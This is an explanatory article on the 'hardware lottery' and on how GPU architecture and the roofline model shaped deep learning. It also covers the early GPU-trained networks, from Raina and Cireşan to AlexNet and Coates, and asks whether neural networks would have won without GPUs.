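# The hardware lottery and lock-in between AI algorithms and GPU architectures

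## What does a GPU do well, and what is the hardware lottery?

A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is the better idea. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, introduced the term in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. People apply it mostly to deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers, and to the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that runs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for games and films. In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. Since then, chip companies have added circuits for the arithmetic that neural networks use most, and researchers have favoured networks that keep those circuits busy. Some in the field think this feedback loop now limits AI to one kind of machine and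 hides ideas that would need another. Others think deep learning won on merit and the chips followed. Much of the disagreement depends on which operations a GPU does fast and which it does slowly.

### From a layer to a matrix product

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, and in the simplest kind of layer every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has one weight for each pairing of input and output, or about 4.2 million weights, and training adjusts them. The weights form a table, or matrix, and computing the 4,096 sums means multiplying the input list by that matrix. A simple function then acts on each sum separately. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero.

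Programs usually run inputs through a layer in batches. With a batch of 512, the input lists become the rows of a second matrix, and the layer multiplies a 512 × 1,024 matrix by a 1,024 × 4,096 one. That takes about 2.1 billion multiplications and as many additions, or about 4.3 billion FLOPs (floating-point operations) in total. The multiplication is dense, meaning the chip processes every entry, including zeros. Other layers also become matrix multiplications. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* explains that a convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, becomes a matrix product when a program unrolls the image's patches into lists.

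A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, has relatively few, complex cores that are good at running long, varied sequences of instructions. A GPU uses its silicon for a much larger number of simple arithmetic units. Nvidia's A100, for example, has 108 "streaming multiprocessors", each running many threads, which are copies of one program working on different data. When some threads wait for data, the multiprocessor switches to others. This only helps if there are plenty of threads, so a job that can't be split into many parallel pieces leaves most of the chip idle, even if the job involves a lot of arithmetic.

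Programmers reach these units through kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. A matrix-product kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns them to multiprocessors, so a small change in matrix size can affect its speed far more than it affects the amount of arithmetic. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives an A100 example in which an output 1,536 columns wide makes exactly 108 tiles, one per multiprocessor. An output 1,544 columns wide makes 117 tiles. The chip processes 108, then runs a second round for the last nine, so the job takes roughly twice as long with only half a percent more arithmetic. Model designers therefore have a reason to prefer some layer widths over others.

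Since the V100 generation, Nvidia's GPUs have also had matrix units, called Tensor Cores, which only multiply small blocks of numbers, 4 × 4 for example. Operations that can't be expressed in blocks run on the ordinary cores. The Tensor Cores now supply most of the speed, and *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes the modern GPU as "a bunch of compute cores that specialize in matmul", with fast memory attached. For the H100, a data-centre GPU, Nvidia's datasheet (2024) lists 67 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOPs per second) from the ordinary cores in 32-bit arithmetic and 1,979 TFLOP/s from the Tensor Cores in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. The second figure applies only to matrices with zeros in a pattern that the chip can skip. For dense matrices the rate is half that, about 989 TFLOP/s, which is still nearly fifteen times the rate of the ordinary cores, though part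 of the difference comes from the shorter number format.

All of these units depend on memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers travel between the chip's main memory and its arithmetic circuits. The H100 moves 3.35 terabytes per second, which is slow compared with the speed of its arithmetic. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says this is because a memory cell takes tens of nanoseconds to respond, while a transistor switches in less than one, and because memory has improved more slowly than computation.

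### The roofline rule

How much the slow memory matters depends on how often the chip reuses each number it loads. The measure of this is arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs an operation does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned it into a rule:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

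The time an operation needs for arithmetic is its FLOPs divided by the chip's peak rate, and the time it needs for memory traffic is its bytes divided by the bandwidth. A good kernel does both at once, so the longer of the two times determines how long the operation takes. The times are equal when the operation's intensity, its FLOPs per byte, equals the peak rate divided by the bandwidth, which Williams and his co-authors call the ridge point. An operation above the ridge point is compute-bound and can reach the peak rate, while one below it is memory-bound and leaves arithmetic units idle. For the H100, the ridge point is 989 trillion FLOPs per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 FLOPs per byte.

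Matrix products can reach that intensity. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N one takes 2MNK FLOPs. In a 16-bit format each number fills two bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves 2(MK + KN + MN) bytes, and the intensity is MNK / (MK + KN + MN). For square matrices of size n, this is n/3. In an example from Nvidia's matrix guide, n is 8,192 and the intensity is 2,730 FLOPs per byte, about nine times the break-even level for an H100. The H100 breaks even when n is a little under 900. Bigger matrices allow more reuse because the arithmetic grows with the cube of n and the data only with the square, as Nvidia explains in its introduction to CUTLASS, a library of matrix kernels.

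When N is 1, a matrix multiplies a single list, so the chip uses each weight it loads only once. Intensity falls to just under 1 FLOP per byte. At a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, that allows about 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of peak.

For the layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an ideal H100 would process one input vector by spending about 2.5 microseconds loading weights and under 9 nanoseconds on arithmetic. Processing 512 input vectors together would take about 4.3 microseconds, so the chip would do 512 times the work in less than twice the time. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the rule of thumb that intensity roughly equals the batch size when the batch is small compared with the layer. A GPU therefore needs a batch of about 300 tokens (the word fragments that a language model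 processes) to be compute-bound.

Real programs run below these peaks (the same chapter puts the H100 at 80 to 85% of its claimed peak), but the peaks are enough to compare machines. For the B200, a later Nvidia chip, MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* uses a round figure of 2,000 TFLOP/s for dense 16-bit work, and SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100* lists a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Ridge point (FLOPs per byte) | Figures from |
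|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Opteron X4 (CPU, two sockets, 64-bit) | 0.074 TFLOP/s | 0.017 TB/s | 4.4 | Williams and colleagues |
| Nvidia V100 (16-bit) | 125 TFLOP/s | 0.9 TB/s | 139 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia A100 (16-bit) | 312 TFLOP/s | 2.04 TB/s | 153 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia H100 (16-bit) | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia B200 (16-bit) | about 2,000 TFLOP/s | 8 TB/s | about 250 | MLC, SemiAnalysis |
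| Google TPU v5e (16-bit) | 197 TFLOP/s | 0.82 TB/s | 240 | How To Scale Your Model |

Most operations fall far below these ridge points. Nvidia's performance guide lists ReLU at 0.25 FLOPs per byte and layer normalization, a rescaling step, at under 10. Ordinary networks contain both but still run well because matrix products do most of the arithmetic. Performance suffers when an algorithm relies mainly on a low-intensity operation.

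How To Scale Your Model includes an exercise in which every input in a batch has its own weight matrix, instead of all of them sharing one. The FLOPs would not change, but the chip would have to load a new matrix for each input. Increasing the batch size would not help, since the weights to load grow as fast as the work. In BF16 the intensity stays near 1, and the H100 is back at 0.3% of peak. So two designs with the same number of FLOPs can differ in speed by a factor of almost 300. Somebody who tried both on a GPU would very likely drop the slower one, and might be right to, but the experiment would have given little evidence about which design learns better.

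### Hooker's three claims

Hooker's essay is about that inference, from "slow on this chip" to "bad idea". She describes the essay as part position paper and part historical review. It makes three claims that can be judged separately: unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks for decades, chips specialized for today's networks now make unusual ideas harder to pursue, and the gap between favoured and unfavoured ideas will grow.

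Hooker's evidence for the delay includes the analytical engine, a general programmable machine that Charles Babbage designed in 1837 but never built, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered his main ideas about a century later, when vacuum tubes made them workable. She finds a similar gap in neural networks. By her dating, researchers had invented backpropagation by 1963. This standard training method sends error signals backwards through a network to compute how each weight should change. Researchers had paired it with convolutional networks by 1989, but the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks widely. Hooker attributes much of this delay to the CPU, which dominated because of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. While general-purpose chips kept improving on schedule, a company that designed a specialised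 chip could expect the next CPU to overtake it. Most of the parallel machines that firms did build in the 1980s and early 1990s favoured logic programming, she writes, and served neural networks poorly, so the delay lasted until researchers turned to GPUs.

The available software also favored some AI approaches over others. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers worked largely in LISP and Prolog. These languages suited logical expressions and therefore symbolic AI, which tried to write knowledge down as explicit rules. Neural networks were cumbersome to program in either language, so their advocates mostly used low-level languages such as C++ until better tools arrived, including Matlab in 1992 and Torch in 2002.

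Some of Hooker's examples fit her definition better than others. Babbage's engine fits only loosely, because it was delayed but did not lose to a rival design that better suited Victorian workshops. LISP and Prolog fit well, since symbolic AI, which they suited, won out over neural networks. But belief in symbolic AI could also have shaped the tools, since people who already held it had good reason to build and teach languages for that approach. Hooker says only that the popularity of symbolic AI is hard to see as independent of its fit with the tools.

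By the roofline rule, large matrix products are among the operations least limited by memory bandwidth, so her account of the CPU needs a correction. She writes that matrix products quickly exhausted the memory bandwidth of CPUs because data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. But the Opteron X4 in the table has a ridge point of 4.4, and a product of 64-bit matrices passes that at a size of about 53 × 53. Such a CPU was limited by its arithmetic speed, which was 74 billion FLOPs per second, against 989 trillion on an H100. (Machines of the 1980s had other limits, and small caches could waste a good deal of bandwidth.) Her claim of a delay still holds, since a network that takes years to train is impractical whatever the cause. GPUs added a very large amount of parallel arithmetic, but their memory lags further behind their arithmetic than a CPU's does.

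Hooker's claim that the hardware lottery still holds back some ideas rests on how companies decide which chips to build. A chip takes years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, and Hooker, citing Google's Jeff Dean, says that this pays off only if the chip stays useful for more than three years. Designers therefore favor operations that are sure to remain in use, and matrix multiplication is the safest of them. Her main example of an idea that suffers is the capsule network, an unusual design for computer vision that ran reasonably well on CPUs and very badly on GPUs and on Google's chips. She also mentions some ways of shrinking a trained network, such as deleting individual weights, that hardware did not yet support, and she predicts that the next generations of chips would fix this. Her prediction concedes that hardware can adapt to new methods, but the concession is limited because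 these methods make mainstream networks cheaper to run, which gives chip companies a commercial reason to support them that they lack for an idea with no customers.

Hooker gives reasons for the growing gap more than evidence of it. Moore's law is fading, so programmers can no longer speed up their programs merely by waiting for the next chip. Hardware is also splitting into specialized types, and good software gets written for the types with many users. The table allows a rough check on one part of this, the penalty for being memory-bound. The ridge point rose about 67-fold from the Opteron to the H100. Some of that comes from shorter number formats, and the rise is about 17-fold when counted per number loaded instead of per byte. Either way, the gap widened a lot in the move from CPUs to GPUs with matrix units. The trend since then is less clear. At 16 bits, the ridge point nearly doubled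 between the A100 and the H100, then fell slightly with the B200. The cloud company Modal notes that the highest ridge point has gone up with each of the last three Nvidia architectures. On the B200, the highest is for a 4-bit format, at about 1,125 FLOPs per byte. But 4-bit numbers are also four times quicker to load than 16-bit ones, so a matrix-vector product in that format performs about 4 FLOPs per byte and reaches a little under 0.4% of peak, almost the same as on the H100. By this measure the gap has been flat for a generation, but the measure is narrow and leaves out everything Hooker says about software.

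Hooker admits a difficulty that affects all three claims. To call a success a lottery win, one has to know how the idea would have done on other hardware, and she writes that "it is hard to model the counterfactual". She says this about new research directions, where data are scarce, but it applies just as much to the past. Her history is also awkward for her argument about the present. It describes neural networks as a good idea that hardware held back, but she now suggests that they may owe their lead to hardware. Both could be true, but the first does nothing to prove the second, and Hooker says only that we "may very well be" in the middle of a lottery now.

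### Vendor lock-in and paradigm lock-in

Lock-in occurs when switching to an alternative would take so much money or effort that users stay with what they have, even if the alternative might be better. In AI hardware, the term covers two situations. Vendor lock-in is dependence on one company's chips and software, here Nvidia's GPUs and CUDA, the platform for programming them. Paradigm lock-in is dependence on one kind of machine, the digital chip built for dense matrix multiplication, regardless of who makes it.

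A lab can switch vendors and still face similar hardware constraints on its algorithms. Google's TPU is an accelerator, a chip built to speed up one class of computation, and it competes directly with Nvidia's products. A lab that moved from Nvidia's H100s to the TPU v5e would have a new supplier, new software and new prices, but it would still need a batch of about 240 tokens to keep the chip busy, compared with about 300 on the H100. Computing with per-input weight matrices would be slow on both chips. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, which engineers use to find bottlenecks, applies the same formula to GPUs and TPUs.

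Hooker criticizes the paradigm that GPUs and TPUs share, and her argument doesn't involve Nvidia's market position. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind researchers, make the same argument on the blog Computer Architecture Today and explain how the paradigm reinforces itself. They argue that frameworks and compilers handle matrix products so well that people recast other problems as chains of them, and the results then justify building more chips of the same kind. Alternatives get no support because they have no users, and without support they can't attract any. They add that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence reduces to matrix products.

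They also give a serious case against worrying. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that the methods that make the best use of growing computation win in the end. On that view, deep learning won fairly, and one common type of machine is an advantage because every improvement to it reaches everyone and ideas compete on equal terms. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg are not persuaded, because the terms are equal only for ideas that use matrix products. They propose making the successful chips more general and easier to program, as Nvidia did when it opened its graphics chips to other kinds of computing.

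If Nvidia itself did that, paradigm lock-in would weaken while vendor lock-in stayed the same or increased. The reverse can also happen. A compiler that let the same model run equally well on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips would make customers less dependent on Nvidia, but it would also make matrix multiplication an even safer basis for the next chip. Evidence about one kind of lock-in therefore often has no bearing on the other. For example, a large model trained entirely on TPUs shows that a lab can do without Nvidia, but not whether anyone could do without matrix multiplication.

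## How did GPUs revive deep neural networks between 2009 and 2012?

Neural networks were out of fashion in 2008. Many researchers had moved on to support vector machines, a mathematically neater way to classify data, according to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history in the newsletter Understanding AI. In 2012, a deep network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. In the years between, several groups trained networks on graphics cards made for computer games. They reported speed-ups of about 3 to more than 70 times, and much of that variation comes from differences in the type of network and the CPU program used for comparison.

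### Programming a graphics card before and after CUDA

Until 2007, researchers who wanted to use a GPU for anything other than graphics had to express their problem as a graphics task. *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023) describes how programmers stored tables of numbers as textures, the images that a game applies to surfaces, and rewrote arithmetic as shading operations. A few groups ran neural networks this way. In 2004, Oh and Jung reported a 20-fold performance gain on an ATI Radeon 9700 PRO. Steinkraus and colleagues got a threefold gain for a two-layer network in 2005, and Chellapilla, Puri and Simard got a three- to fourfold gain for a convolutional network that processed documents in 2006. Rella, the source for these figures, mentions a CPU baseline for Steinkraus and Chellapilla but none for Oh and Jung, so the 20-fold gain isn't directly comparable with the others.

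Nvidia announced CUDA in late 2006 and released the first version in 2007. It let programmers write kernels in a language close to C. ATI launched a rival system, Close to Metal, in 2006, but its new owner AMD later dropped it for the open standard OpenCL. CUDA became the usual choice and, much later, a barrier to Nvidia's competitors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hoped that scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Investors were unimpressed, and Understanding AI quotes the New Yorker's reporting that Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008 and that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009, then declined for three years.

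Hooker calls the arrival of GPUs in AI "a hardware fluke". This is fair in that nobody designed these chips, or CUDA, with neural networks in mind. But Nvidia deliberately opened its chips to general computing, at great expense, before there was much of a market for it. Luck therefore better explains which application succeeded on the chips than why they could do general computing at all.

### What a single gaming card could do

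In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) measured a much bigger speedup than most earlier work had. They trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data, on one Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores and 1 GB of memory. They ran the same training on a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU with a highly optimized matrix library. For a small layer with 0.6 million weights, a million training examples took 38.6 seconds on the GPU and 497 seconds on the CPU, 12.9 times as long. For the largest layer, with 45 million weights, the same number took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU, 72.6 times as long. (Rella mistakenly credits the 29-minute result to Bengio and colleagues.) A four-layer network with about 100 million weights now took around a day to train instead of several weeks.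 The published deep belief networks the team listed for comparison had fewer than 4 million weights.

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on the graphics card took about 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic took 0.5% of that time, and copying numbers to and from the card took the rest. The team therefore kept all the weights in the card's memory throughout training and sent over the examples in large chunks.

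Raina and colleagues' timings suggest that the GPU's speed-up grew with network size mainly because the CPU program became less efficient, although they credit the GPU's greater efficiency with large matrices. From a layer of 4.2 million weights to one of 36.9 million, an 8.8-fold increase, the GPU's time grew 7.5-fold and the CPU's time grew 31-fold. The GPU's time per weight fell modestly, so most of the rise in the speed-up, from 16 to 68, came from the CPU program getting slower per weight. A CPU program that handled large matrices better would have narrowed the gap. Against a single CPU core, which is a less demanding baseline, the highest speed-up would be about 130.

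The gain also depended on the algorithm. When each patch of an image had its own set of weights, the speed-up was only about tenfold, because the GPU had to do many small matrix products instead of a few large ones. For sparse coding, a method that describes each input as a combination of a few building blocks, the team wrote a new algorithm to suit the GPU and got a 5- to 15-fold speed-up.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the same model of card to test their suspicion that plain deep networks might just need more training. Many researchers thought that plain backpropagation failed in deep networks because the error signals shrink exponentially as they pass back through the layers, so they used special architectures or pre-trained each layer on unlabelled data. Cireşan's team trained five plain networks, with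 between 1.3 and 12.1 million weights, on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them reserved for testing. Before each pass through the training images, the program slightly stretched, rotated and distorted them, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice.

The best network misclassified 0.35% of the 10,000 test digits after 114.5 hours of training, narrowly beating the previous record of 0.39%. More importantly, it did so with plain backpropagation, without pre-training or a specialised design. An earlier plain network with a single hidden layer of 800 units had an error rate of 0.70%. The GPU ran the training routines 40 times faster than the computer's CPU, a 2.66 GHz Core 2 Quad, and distorted the images about 10 times faster. On the CPU alone, training would have taken roughly six months.

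The card's main advantage in this case was memory bandwidth, even though a GPU's memory lags far behind its arithmetic. The team updated the weights after every image, so each step multiplied a matrix by a single list of numbers, the case in which the roofline rule sets the lowest limit on speed. The 12.1 million weights fill about 48 megabytes, too much for the caches of a CPU of the time. But the GPU could read its main memory at 115 gigabytes per second while computing a layer's outputs, compared with 17 for the two-socket Opteron machine of 2008. Even a memory-bound program can therefore run much faster on a GPU than on a CPU. These figures imply a speedup of about seven from bandwidth alone, so part of the 40-fold speedup may again be due to how the CPU program was written.

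In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (March 2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several networks. The same year, the team moved on to convolutional networks and photographs in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They tested these networks on MNIST and two sets of images much smaller than those in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Hooker lists the paper as the first of several jumps in performance on ImageNet, although a support vector machine won the 2011 ImageNet contest.

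### AlexNet

A convolutional network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, now known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, which had 60 million weights and 650,000 units. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from about 1.2 million labelled examples. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards.

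Each card had 3 GB of memory, too little to hold the network. Its 60 million 32-bit weights took up only 0.24 GB, but the program also had to store the outputs of every layer for every image in the batch, which backpropagation uses to calculate corrections to the weights. It stored a correction for each weight as well. In slides for the contest, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported using about 2 GB of memory per card, or 4 GB in all.

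Krizhevsky put half of each layer's filters on each card. Sending data between the cards takes time, so he let them exchange results only at certain layers. In the third convolutional layer, every filter received the outputs of both cards, while in the fourth and fifth each filter received only those on its own card. The designers chose this pattern of connections because of how much two gaming cards could store and how fast they could communicate, not because of a theory of vision. The two-card network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, which was small enough for one card. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses.

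In the contest, the Toronto team's top-5 error was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The team averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on a larger ImageNet release. A single network of the standard kind had an error of about 18% on the validation images, still far below the runner-up's error.

It's hard to say how much faster this was than training on a CPU. Understanding AI puts the speed-up at "hundreds of times" but gives no source, and Krizhevsky and colleagues published no CPU timing for comparison. Raina and Cireşan measured speed-ups of 5 to 73 times on a single card. Krizhevsky's two newer cards may have been faster still.

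The revival depended on larger datasets as well as faster chips. Understanding AI notes that AlexNet's design differed little from networks that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, had built in the 1990s. But AlexNet had 60 million weights, while one of LeCun's networks, described in 1998, had 60,000. Training a network as large as AlexNet takes a great many examples, which ImageNet supplied. Fei-Fei Li's team had built ImageNet between 2007 and 2009, with 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Li first planned to pay students to pick and label the images, but she and her colleague Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, finished in two years.

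Even so, the network overfitted badly, learning its training images too closely to do well on new ones. To reduce this, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of the photographs. They also used a new method called dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the last layers with probability one half at every training step, so that units can't rely on particular other units being present. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps the network needed, so it was partly a way of using extra computing power to improve accuracy.

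The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, reduced the computation needed for training. Older networks mostly used the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs, so the error signals passing through it become very small. ReLU avoids this flattening for positive inputs by leaving them unchanged. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that ReLU reached a given training error in a sixth of the time that tanh needed. This speedup was larger than the threefold one Steinkraus got by moving a network to a GPU, and ReLU would have worked just as well on a CPU.

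AlexNet is weaker evidence about hardware than its fame suggests, because it combined new chips, new data and new methods. The work of Cireşan's team on handwritten digits is a cleaner test. They used tanh and no dropout on a data set from 1998, and mainly made the networks larger and trained them longer. But handwritten digit recognition was already nearly solved, and success on it did not convince the field. Whether deep learning needed GPUs to succeed is a separate question, and another way to train a very large network already existed in 2012.

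### Sixteen thousand CPU cores or twelve GPUs

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), presented at a conference in 2012, described Google's alternative to GPUs. The researchers trained a network with a billion weights for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. The network learned to compress and reconstruct each of 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, and the researchers then checked whether any of its units responded to particular things. The best unit for faces told them apart from other images with 81.7% accuracy, and the best for cats reached about 75%, compared with 64.8% for answering "no" every time.

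Google's software split each copy of the network across 169 machines and ran five copies at once on different parts of the data. Each unit looked at only a small region of the layer below, largely to reduce traffic between machines. After further training on labelled images, the network correctly identified 15.8% of ImageNet photographs among 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result. Without the YouTube stage, it still reached 13.6%. Deep networks could therefore set records on a CPU cluster too, but this required a thousand machines.

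A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the main experiment with GPUs. ("COTS HPC" means high-performance computing with commodity, off-the-shelf parts.) They used three servers, each with two quad-core processors and four GTX 680 cards, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. Hooker incorrectly reports two CPU cores and four GPUs, apparently taking the specification of one server and counting its processors as cores. The reduction was still very large, from 1,000 machines to three, and training took "a couple of days".

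Coates and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Google's, but with a network of 1.8 billion weights and a slightly different training procedure. Their best unit for faces scored 88.2%, higher than Google's, and their best unit for cats scored 73.0%, slightly lower than Google's.

The comparison also doesn't show how many CPU cores one GPU can replace. Dividing Google's 16,000 cores by the Coates team's 12 GPUs gives about 1,300 cores per GPU, ten times the highest figure that Raina's measurements support. Newer GPUs explain part of the difference, but Google's cores also spent some of their time reading data and sending messages, and communication among a thousand machines takes a lot of time. The Coates team linked its servers with InfiniBand, a fast network used in supercomputers. It estimated that copying the corrections for 250 million weights over ordinary Ethernet would take at least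 8 seconds, while a GPU computed them in milliseconds per image.

| Work | Hardware | Weights | Training time | Speed-up and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | 1 GTX 280 | 45 million (largest timed layer) | 29 minutes per million examples | 72.6 times a dual-core CPU |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | 1 GTX 280 | 12.1 million | 114.5 hours | 40 times the computer's own CPU |
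| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | 2 GTX 580 | 60 million | 5 to 6 days | no CPU timing |
| Le and colleagues, 2012 | 16,000 CPU cores | 1 billion | 3 days | no GPU timing |
| Coates and colleagues, 2013 | 12 GTX 680, 24 CPU cores | over 1 billion | "a couple of days" | 3 machines against Google's 1,000 |

To get this performance, Coates and colleagues had to change the network. When every unit takes input from its own small region, most entries in the weight matrix are zero, and routines for dense matrices don't help. Their first kernel reached 300 billion FLOPs per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the units into blocks that shared the same input region, which made each block an ordinary dense matrix product, and aimed for blocks of 96 units and batches of 96 images. The main routines then ran at 700 to 890 billion FLOPs per second, compared with 1,080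 billion for a plain dense product. This is a clear early case of researchers reshaping a network to suit GPUs, which process dense matrices more efficiently, though they reported it as a useful engineering trick.

The team also trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 servers in about three days. Its best units were worse at picking out faces, bodies and cats than those of the smaller network. GPUs had made large networks practical to train, but size alone didn't improve the results of this unsupervised method.

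### Nvidia's turn towards deep learning

Nvidia was slow to notice its new customers. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto used CUDA to train a network for speech recognition, and Hinton told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. By his account in the New Yorker, quoted by Understanding AI, Nvidia refused when he then asked for a free one.

Within months of AlexNet, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton had formed with Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Other groups adopted the same hardware, which made Nvidia's GPUs the standard for training neural networks. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of ready-made kernels for neural networks. The timing fits the usual story that AlexNet turned the company towards deep learning, although at least one Nvidia researcher, Bryan Catanzaro, who co-wrote Coates's 2013 paper, was working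 on it before the company made it a priority. After AlexNet, Nvidia had a commercial reason to build for neural networks, which it had lacked when researchers first took up its gaming cards.

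## Would deep learning have won without GPUs?

Most histories of AlexNet treat its two gaming cards as a cause of its success. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls the reuse of graphics chips a "lucky ticket" in the hardware lottery, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls GPUs a "game changer". Without GPUs, neural networks might never have displaced their rivals, or might have done so later or in a different form. Evidence about one of these possibilities often has little bearing on the others. Neural networks would very probably have won anyway, and a delay of several years seems more likely than one of several decades. It is harder to know what form they would have taken, especially after the first successes.

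### The case that they would have won anyway

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, so they make up for its limits by adding their own knowledge of chess or speech. This helps for a while, but then progress flattens and a simpler method on a faster machine overtakes theirs. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search with self-play succeeded at Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

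If Sutton is right, GPUs affected only when deep learning won. His chess and speech examples support this, since both predate the use of GPUs for AI. But his argument is about search and learning in general. Hidden Markov models won the speech contest, and deep networks later replaced them, so a method can win by using more computation without being a neural network. Sutton also treats computation as one quantity that gets cheaper for everyone, but a better chip helps some methods far more than others, and even his chess example involved special hardware.

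Neural networks' record on CPUs is more direct evidence. Banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to process checks by the mid-1990s. At one point the networks read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States, according to the journalist Cade Metz, as quoted in Understanding AI. A Google network set an ImageNet record using 16,000 CPU cores and no GPUs. Progress on the main rival, support vector machines, was meanwhile stalling. They won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, but the second winner barely improved on the first.

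In *Would we have invented GPUs just to run ANNs?* (ANNs are artificial neural networks), the blogger lsusr imagines a history in which video games use different mathematics, so graphics chips are useless for neural networks. Companies would then design chips for neural networks only if the networks had already proved useful on CPUs. lsusr puts the GPU's advantage at about tenfold and thinks that people would have used neural networks even without it, and that this use would have paid for custom chips, which would now be several years behind today's actual chips.

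The history of custom chips gives this last step mixed support. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) cites several attempts in the 1990s to build hardware for neural networks. Hooker describes two such chips as promising but short-lived, and blames the cost of redesigning custom silicon and the lack of a consumer market. The market for check-reading was evidently too small to sustain them. Gaming created a big enough market, and Schmidhuber notes that competition for gamers drove down the price of GPUs, so researchers got a cheap parallel chip that others had paid to develop.

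A custom chip would have had no such subsidy, but its prospects were better in the 2010s than in the 1990s. *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that economies of scale favoured general-purpose chips until Moore's law slowed and demand for AI grew. Google, which had used a thousand machines for one neural network, could also have spent the two to three years and $30–80 million that Hooker says a new chip typically takes. lsusr's conclusion is therefore plausible, but it is a judgement about what companies would have done, which no experiment can check.

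### How large the GPU's advantage was

Published speed-ups vary too much to show how far deep learning depended on GPUs. Thompson and colleagues' *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) reports gains of 5 to 15 times at first and more than 35 times by 2012. Schmidhuber gives a factor of 50 or more. NVIDIA's *Accelerating AI with GPUs* equates 12 GPUs with 2,000 CPUs, or about 167 CPUs per GPU. As with Raina's timings, part of each speed-up may come from comparing the GPU with a slow CPU program.

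Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, tried to remove this effect by tuning the code for both chips. They compared a GTX 280, the gaming card that Raina's and Cireşan's teams had used, with an Intel Core i7-960, a quad-core CPU. On 14 kernels from fields such as finance, physics simulation and image processing, the GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average. It did best at collision detection, where its texture circuits made it 14.9 times as fast, but it was slower than the CPU at sorting and at running a physics solver. The team didn't train a neural network, but two of the kernels perform operations that convolutional networks need. The GPU was 3.9 times as fast at multiplying dense matrices (364 billion FLOPs per second, against the CPU's 94 billion) and 2.8 times as fast at convolution.

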